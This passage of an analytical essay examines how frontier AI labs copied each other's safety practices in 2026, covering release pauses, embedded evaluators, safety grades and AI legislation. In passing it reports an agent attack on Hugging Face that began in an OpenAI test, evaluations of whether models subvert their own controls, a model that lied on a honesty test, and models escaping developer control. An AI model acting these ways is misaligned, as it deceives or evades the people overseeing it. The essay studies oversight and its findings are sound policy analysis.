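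Government pressure better explains OpenAI's caution in September than its caution in August. According to Axios, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in the second week of September. That was too late to explain the first pause, but the inquiry may have made OpenAI more afraid of a second public accident. The White House accord, in which the main labs promised to police themselves, came on 29 September, after OpenAI had paused a second time and newspapers had reported that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

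Anthropic may still have had an indirect effect. Its Mythos release had already shown that a lab could hold back a valuable model and remain a leading company, which would have made it easier for OpenAI's managers to defend a pause to investors. But this is a guess about private conversations at OpenAI, and the company's accidents explain the pauses well enough on their own.

### The limits on Astra, Argon and Muse

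OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra looks much more like an imitation of Anthropic. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Two days later it began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI planned to sell the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and to give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

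Most customers waited only days for Astra, compared with months for Mythos. A company that sells a restricted version widely and reserves the risky abilities for selected users keeps most of its revenue, so c and g in the copying condition are both small. Rivals should be more willing to copy this arrangement than a long delay. OpenAI may well have taken the idea from the Mythos release, though its own framework and its embarrassment over Hugging Face also gave it reasons to limit access.

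Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to 9to5Google. This was four weeks after Astra's launch and a day after the White House accord, so the timing is consistent with Google imitating other labs and with it wanting to please the government. A shortage of computing power could also explain the restricted access, since it gives companies a practical reason to start with a few customers.

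Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He used the delay to argue that companies can make such decisions themselves. He publicized it three days after Amodei's essay, even though he disagreed with the essay's main proposal. That fits Amodei's claim that nobody wants to look irresponsible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused the delay.

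Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei's call for a slower pace but expected research to continue at much the same speed. He suggested that companies could instead keep newly developed capabilities from the public. Delaying a release protects people from misuse of the model, but the lab can still use the model internally to help build the next one. The delay therefore does much less to reduce the danger that AI systems will improve faster than people can control them. Addressing that danger means delaying training or internal use, and Anthropic announced both kinds of delay in November.

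### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns its basic abilities from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company was not responding to an incident or a credible fear of one, and that he would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that existing models stayed on sale.

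Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, described several other steps:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use.
- Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run models. More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders.
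- Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- Before using a major new algorithm in training, it would assess how safe the algorithm was and how easily people could monitor the resulting model.

The company was also holding back general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's proposals.

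Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. He put Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that gap. The loss may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a note to the essay, expected this research to make up for part of the delay.

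The 14-day wait may well slow Anthropic less than moving more than 100 people to security. Even if all capability research stopped during the wait, the company would lose only two weeks per model, and the research can continue with older models. Senior engineers who spend months on security aren't making the next model more capable during that time.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, doubts that any of this deserves much credit. It points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also already told investors, in a 26 October filing, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. The blogger does believe that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

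The filing also helps date the decision, which Anthropic must have made by late October, before it told investors on 10 November that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. That was after OpenAI's two pauses, so Anthropic could have been following OpenAI. Staff may also have influenced the decision. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. If Anthropic was responding to them, researchers' preferences were changing a lab's behaviour, as Amodei says they do. But these researchers already worked at Anthropic, and their influence did not depend on a rival setting an example.

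Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Still, investors showed no sign of panic over a six-week delay.

### How rivals answered, and what everyone released meanwhile

Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They announced no new delay to match Anthropic's, but pointed to OpenAI's September pause and its recent publication of figures on how well its models predict text, which OpenAI considers competitively sensitive. They also called for shared standards, so that more careful companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. In the copying condition, such standards would lower g, the business a lab wins by skipping a precaution. OpenAI's reply was therefore more a request for common rules than an attempt to outdo Anthropic on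 restraint.

On the same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was no way forward without regulation. The Axios article reports no delay by either man's company and includes no response from Meta or xAI. Labs plan training runs months ahead, though, so none could have matched Anthropic's delay by the first days of December.

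All five companies also launched models between August and November.

| Company | What it held back | What it released, August to November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | Training, twice, and GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 |
| Google | Wide access to Gemini 4 Argon at launch | Four Gemini 4 models from mid-October, ending with Neon |
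| Meta | A Muse model | Muse Glimmer |
| xAI | Nothing known | Grok 4.6 |

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker dates Google's Neon to 18 November. 9to5Mac reported the launches of Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, and the Hindustan Times reported the launch of Muse Glimmer.

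OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and by Thanksgiving it had released what Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, calls Astra 6.2. Customers waited less than two months beyond October for a newer Astra, so the most dramatic withdrawal of the year interrupted OpenAI's sales only briefly. This could still be a good result if OpenAI fixed the fault that had stopped version 6.1, because the purpose of holding a model back is to repair it.

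### Does a careful lab have to be at the frontier?

Amodei admits that the lead that gives Anthropic more influence also speeds up the whole field. Remmelt Ellen and other critics of Anthropic object that its presence makes every lab hurry, which brings forward the dangers it warns about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as racing towards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, in order to race to the top, and drawing its rivals into both races.

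A leading lab could hurry its rivals by winning their customers with a better model, which gives them a reason to finish their own sooner. Commercial success also attracts money to the whole industry. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. An investor who believed that figure would have good reason to fund Anthropic's competitors too.

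Amodei's defenders can reply that the field would have moved almost as fast without Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs were already competing. They can also argue that only a lab with a lead can use it for safety, and the Mythos release is their best example. Suppose a lab finishes a model in month 0, gives it to defenders in month 2, and releases it to everyone in month 4, roughly as Anthropic did. A rival later finishes an equally skilled model and immediately releases it to everyone. The rival's dates below are invented.

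| Rival finishes in | Everyone has such a model from | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | Month 4 | 2 months |
| Month 3 | Month 3 | 1 month |
| Month 2 | Month 2 | None |

On this schedule, a lab with a lead of two months or less could not have given defenders any head start. This supports Amodei's view that position matters and gives him a reason to want the lead even if no one copies Anthropic.

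The same arithmetic can support his critics. Suppose the rival that finishes in month 5 would have finished in month 7 without Anthropic to compete with. Without Anthropic, attackers would have waited three months longer for such a model. So Anthropic gave defenders two months alone with the model but took away three months in which nobody would have had it. The two months may be worth more for repairing software, since defenders need the model to find the flaws, but the three months would probably be worth more for passing a law or improving alignment. If the rival would have finished in month 5 anyway, Anthropic brought the date forward by only one month, and the staged release looks much better. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how much Anthropic speeds up other labs, which neither side has measured.

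Some kinds of influence don't require a frontier model. METR sells no models, but it came up with the idea behind the labs' safety frameworks. It needed a frontier lab to be the first to adopt the idea, but that lab didn't have to be in the lead. A company in second place could also have tested whether customers accept strict filters and published its safety research. The case for being in front is strongest for staged releases and other measures that work only until a rival catches up.

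Release dates are poor evidence of how much labs hurry each other. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. But OpenAI had publicly discussed the dangers of the unreleased Astra on 7 August, as Reuters reported, so Fable 5.1 can have changed Astra's launch date by a few weeks at most. A company can also move a launch by days to spoil a rival's publicity without having trained the model any faster. The dates when labs start training runs and order computing power, compared before and after a rival's advance, would be better evidence, but labs keep most of them secret.

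Anthropic's delay could test both the critics' view and Amodei's theory, if outsiders ever learn enough about its rivals' schedules. If the critics are right that Anthropic hurries everyone, its rivals should feel less pressure and slow down a little while it waits. Amodei's theory also predicts more caution, but in public, with rivals adopting similar delays or security measures and using them to attract staff. If the rivals keep to their schedules and gain six weeks on Anthropic, that would count against both accounts. Google's launch of Neon three weeks after Anthropic's October filing doesn't help decide between them, because Google had probably trained the model before Anthropic disclosed its delay.

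## Outside checks: embedded evaluators and safety grades

Competition can reward safety only if customers, recruits and officials can tell a careful company from a careless one. They usually can't see how thoroughly a company tested a model, how well it guards the weights or what its agents did in a failed experiment. The term v in the copying condition represents how well these outsiders can tell the difference. With the earlier numbers (c = 1, g = 2, r = 4 and no legal penalty), a company copies a safeguard only if v is above 0.75.

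Outsiders can also wrongly distrust a lab that has the safeguard. Suppose they catch a lab without it 90% of the time, but also suspect a lab with it 30% of the time. Having the safeguard then lowers the chance of suspicion by only 60 percentage points, so v is in effect 0.6 and copying isn't worthwhile. If outsiders cut their false suspicions to 5%, v rises to 0.85 and copying becomes worthwhile again. A good outside check therefore also has to clear careful labs. Candid labs are the most exposed to false suspicion, because a lab that publishes its accidents can look worse than one that hides them.

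Before 2026, outside experts mostly tested models that a company gave them or commented on the company's own tests. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results without repeating the work, which needed a lot of computing power. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such assessors can improve a test, but they see only what the company shows them. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with nearly an employee's access to a lab's models and staff, can look for problems that nobody thought to report.

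### Anthropic's evaluators

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would have them too, with "employee-like access". At that point Altman was copying only a promise, which takes little effort to make and which everyone can see. Giving outsiders the access is riskier, because they may learn trade secrets.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The choice was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluation, although it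 said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is much stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public without revealing the redacted material.

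Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose its inspectors and its regulator can order it to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators who will see more and publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

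Anthropic may not have offered METR these terms unprompted. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, though one of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. METR probably had some bargaining power, because both companies had publicly promised evaluators and few organisations could do the work.

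### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.
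- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses what goes on inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

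These terms fall well short of an employee's access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. This rule could deter the employees with the most to report. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

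Apollo did win some protection. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. The right is valuable because readers can discount a favourable report if they know what the assessors couldn't check.

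OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he points out that none of the four tasks involves checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. In his last week there, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more.

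OpenAI has therefore copied part of Anthropic's practice, though Anthropic may not deserve all the credit for this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Still, safety researchers spotted the gap between the promise and the terms within a day. If OpenAI wants to hire these researchers, it has a reason to narrow that gap.

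Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, agreeing to independent evaluation, but none of them is known to have given outsiders employee-like access. However, Google and Meta (though not xAI) had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that METR ran in February and March, before the September pledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

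Evaluators also need enough time. METR and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

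In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, because the model couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR pointed out that this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer showed its limits. People who use a model every day know a lot about it, but 16 is a small sample, and the employees all worked for the company that wanted to show the risk was low.

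METR's next review covered the August report's argument about misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Mowshowitz summarised METR's position in late October as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

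METR had much better access for its work on automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. The disagreement with Anthropic still matters because crossing the threshold triggers extra duties under the company's policy.

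METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So some of the best-informed outsiders had underestimated the change until METR looked inside the company, which is strong evidence that access is useful. Mowshowitz was less impressed because he thought the labs had been saying much the same thing for months.

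Readers can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason for some secrecy, but the secrecy means the public has to trust METR's judgement. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's, provided METR doesn't soften its findings to keep its access.

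It evidently felt free to disagree with Anthropic about the threshold. The review may have influenced Anthropic's announcement to investors five days later, but McCandlish had already said on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis. He also said that METR's research on the speed-up was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it, so that research can't show how well the programme works.

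### GPT-5.3-Codex, and a rule with no referee

An evaluator may establish what a company did but have no power to decide whether the company broke its own rules. OpenAI was accused of breaking its rules in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. Her group, the Midas Project, monitors companies' safety policies.

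OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that OpenAI had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

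Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the framework wasn't ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's account of what it meant is right, the rule is poor, because a company that can't measure the trigger can't tell when to apply the safeguard. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the dispute before the model went on sale, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed.

Critics could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published page 29. A company that expects public criticism, but no ruling on whether the criticism is right, has a reason to publish less next time. A referee could weaken that incentive by clearing companies whose reading of a rule is reasonable.

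xAI tested an even clearer rule. In August 2025 it wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher doubts that auditing alone would be enough. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its "frontier compliance framework", because in her view the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

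### The AI Safety Index

Comparing companies through public grades is cheaper than putting evaluators inside all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

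| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's drop may be smaller than it looks, because it missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. A customer who picks the top company in the index is therefore picking the best of a group that the panel considers unsafe.

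The panel worked from public documents and a questionnaire, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. It couldn't inspect unreleased models or see whether staff followed the published policies. A company that takes precautions but doesn't write about them can get the same grade as one that takes none. The index also rewards some political positions. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, against building superintelligence.

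OpenAI's grade for risk assessment shows how much such a method can miss. The institute ranked OpenAI first in that area for its broad range of tests and work with outside testers, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests, came the next month. The grade may have fairly reflected how widely OpenAI tested its models, but readers couldn't tell from it that the tests themselves could be dangerous.

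No company is known to have changed a practice because of its grade. Meta is the most plausible exception because it published a more detailed safety framework and moved up two places. But the institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and those deadlines are a simpler explanation for Meta's change. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades and only one received a higher grade. This does not suggest that companies are competing for better grades, although two new indicators, on military use and safety incidents, may have lowered some scores. The institute also urged Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, and Anthropic has not done so.

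### Crash-test stars and Responsible Care

Car makers responded to public scores much more strongly. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crashes new cars and publishes star ratings, released its first results in February 1997. Manufacturers complained that the standard was too strict for any car ever to earn four stars for occupant protection, but Volvo's S40 earned four that July. The Rover 100 received one star, and Rover stopped making it within about a year.

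Crash testers have advantages that AI evaluators lack. They can get the same car as any customer and wreck it without the manufacturer's permission, whereas METR can't study an unreleased model unless a lab gives it access. Insurance companies fund the best-known private tester in the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and they save money when cars protect people better. Nobody with a comparable interest in accurate results pays for AI evaluation.

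Even so, some manufacturers improved only what the testers measured. In 2016 the Insurance Institute examined seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in a crash test of the driver's-side front corner. When it struck the passenger's side instead, only one did well enough for the same rating. AI companies could likewise improve only what a published safety test measures, which is a reason to let evaluators choose their own questions.

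Car buyers also want to survive a crash, so r is large. Manufacturers were slower to improve protection for pedestrians, who don't choose the car that hits them. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of a car's overall rating, so a company that neglected it could lose stars that buyers cared about. Customers notice an AI's reliability but not its protection against biological weapons, and an AI grade could likewise combine the two.

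The chemical industry's experience is less encouraging. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices. Their trade association made it a condition of membership but set no explicit penalties for companies that fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with other chemical companies and found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members.

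With AI safety frameworks, as with Responsible Care, it is easy to see which companies have signed up but harder to see which ones comply. A weak performer may gain the most from joining, because it then shares the reputation of the careful members. King and Lenox could find this out in Responsible Care only because an American law already required plants to publish how much of each toxic chemical they released.

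## Laws that bind every developer

A company that loses no customers, staff or reputation by going without a safeguard has no commercial reason to copy one. Eight signatories of the Seoul commitments, for instance, still had no safety framework at the end of 2025. Adler called for raising the floor to address this kind of gap. A law can give such companies a reason to act that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them, because a penalty adds to f in the copying condition.

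Legislators can copy a leading lab's practice, but they can also act too early. Amodei said in June 2026 that Anthropic had at first asked only for transparency laws because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly how AI's dangers would appear. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. If companies had to disclose their tests and report serious incidents, legislators could use that evidence to write more precise rules later.

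### What the existing laws require

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law. Since January 2026, it has required every large developer of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, in its final version, closely resembles it. Illinois passed SB 315 early in 2026. Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power than the California and New York laws do.

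In the table, a dagger (†) marks duties that leading labs had already taken on voluntarily.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same developers | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ calculations |
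| What they must publish | Safety framework†, and a report on each new frontier model† | Safety framework†, and a report on each new frontier model† | A summary of the training data |
| Incidents they must report to officials | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, for the most capable models |
| Testing and audits | Assess catastrophic risks† and disclose any role for outside evaluators; no compulsory audit | Similar to California | Test the most capable models† and reduce their risks†; the European Commission can run its own tests |
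| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the company also puts the model on the EU market |
| Power to block a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

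Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore already doing most of what the American laws require. So the laws were easy for them to accept, and mainly affect companies that had been doing less.

Neither state law requires a particular level of safety. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. Because the law penalises companies that break their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic, for example, has a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes as proof that a lab will write one document for the law and another "for real". He can't see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it chose to.

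European companies face a similar uncertainty about what counts as enough. Most large developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code is formally voluntary and binds neither companies nor courts. But the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they can count on "increased trust".

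Transparency laws may do more by letting outsiders compare developers than by threatening fines. When every large developer has to publish its framework and report on its models, customers, recruits and journalists can compare companies that would otherwise have stayed silent. SB 53 could therefore strengthen the race to the top even if California never fined anyone.

### How large a fine has to be

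In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in about eight minutes.

To see how this affects the copying condition, suppose customers don't pay for a safeguard, so r is zero. It costs a lab of Anthropic's size $50 million, and going without it would win the lab another $100 million of business. The lab adopts it only if the expected penalty exceeds $150 million. Suppose each law requires the safeguard, and a company without it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum fine for a single violation. I invented these figures, but the maximum fines are the ones set by the laws.

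| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty (f) | More than $150 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | No |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | No |
| EU | $1.95 billion | $195 million | Yes |

Even if California caught every violation, it would need to prove 150 separate ones to change the lab's decision. The EU could change it if the chance of enforcement were above about 8%. State enforcement may still deter labs more than the fines alone would, because a lawsuit by an attorney general also brings bad publicity. But publicity works through customers and staff, and the companies that most need a legal minimum have little to fear from either.

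Even the European fine is too small to make a lab accept a long delay. If holding back a model for a few months would lose the lab $5 billion, a guaranteed fine of $1.95 billion wouldn't persuade it to wait. A regulator with the power to keep the model off the market has much more influence, because the lab then can't win the extra business by going ahead. In the copying condition, a fine raises f, whereas the power to block removes g. This is the main reason the American debate in 2026 moved from publishing information to stopping models.

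### The federal proposals

Congress has passed no law on AI safety. In June, Amodei proposed one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. He wanted compulsory tests in the four areas he had named, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. He also asked for minimum security standards and protection against political favouritism or arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's accompanying framework would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic wanted any federal override of state law to be "surgical".

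In July two members of the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways that matter for enforcement. Six weeks later, Amodei set out five principles that were stronger than the draft in nearly all of those ways.

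| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | Amodei's principles (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence and must meet standards | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government staff or licensed organisations |
| Who can stop a model | The government, in an emergency | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A regulator, through a defined procedure |
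| Power to write new rules | Broad | Almost none | An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards they require |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them | Overrides them, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

Anthropic's draft bill allowed a judge to stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that this language resembles that of California's SB 53. But SB 53 uses those numbers to define the disasters a company has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft used them to define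 what the government must prove before it can act. That is much harder, because a model's dangerous skills may be obvious long before anyone can show that a particular disaster is imminent.

The judge would also have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's objection that the draft did not require the judge to consider anything on the other side, such as the harm from leaving the model on sale.

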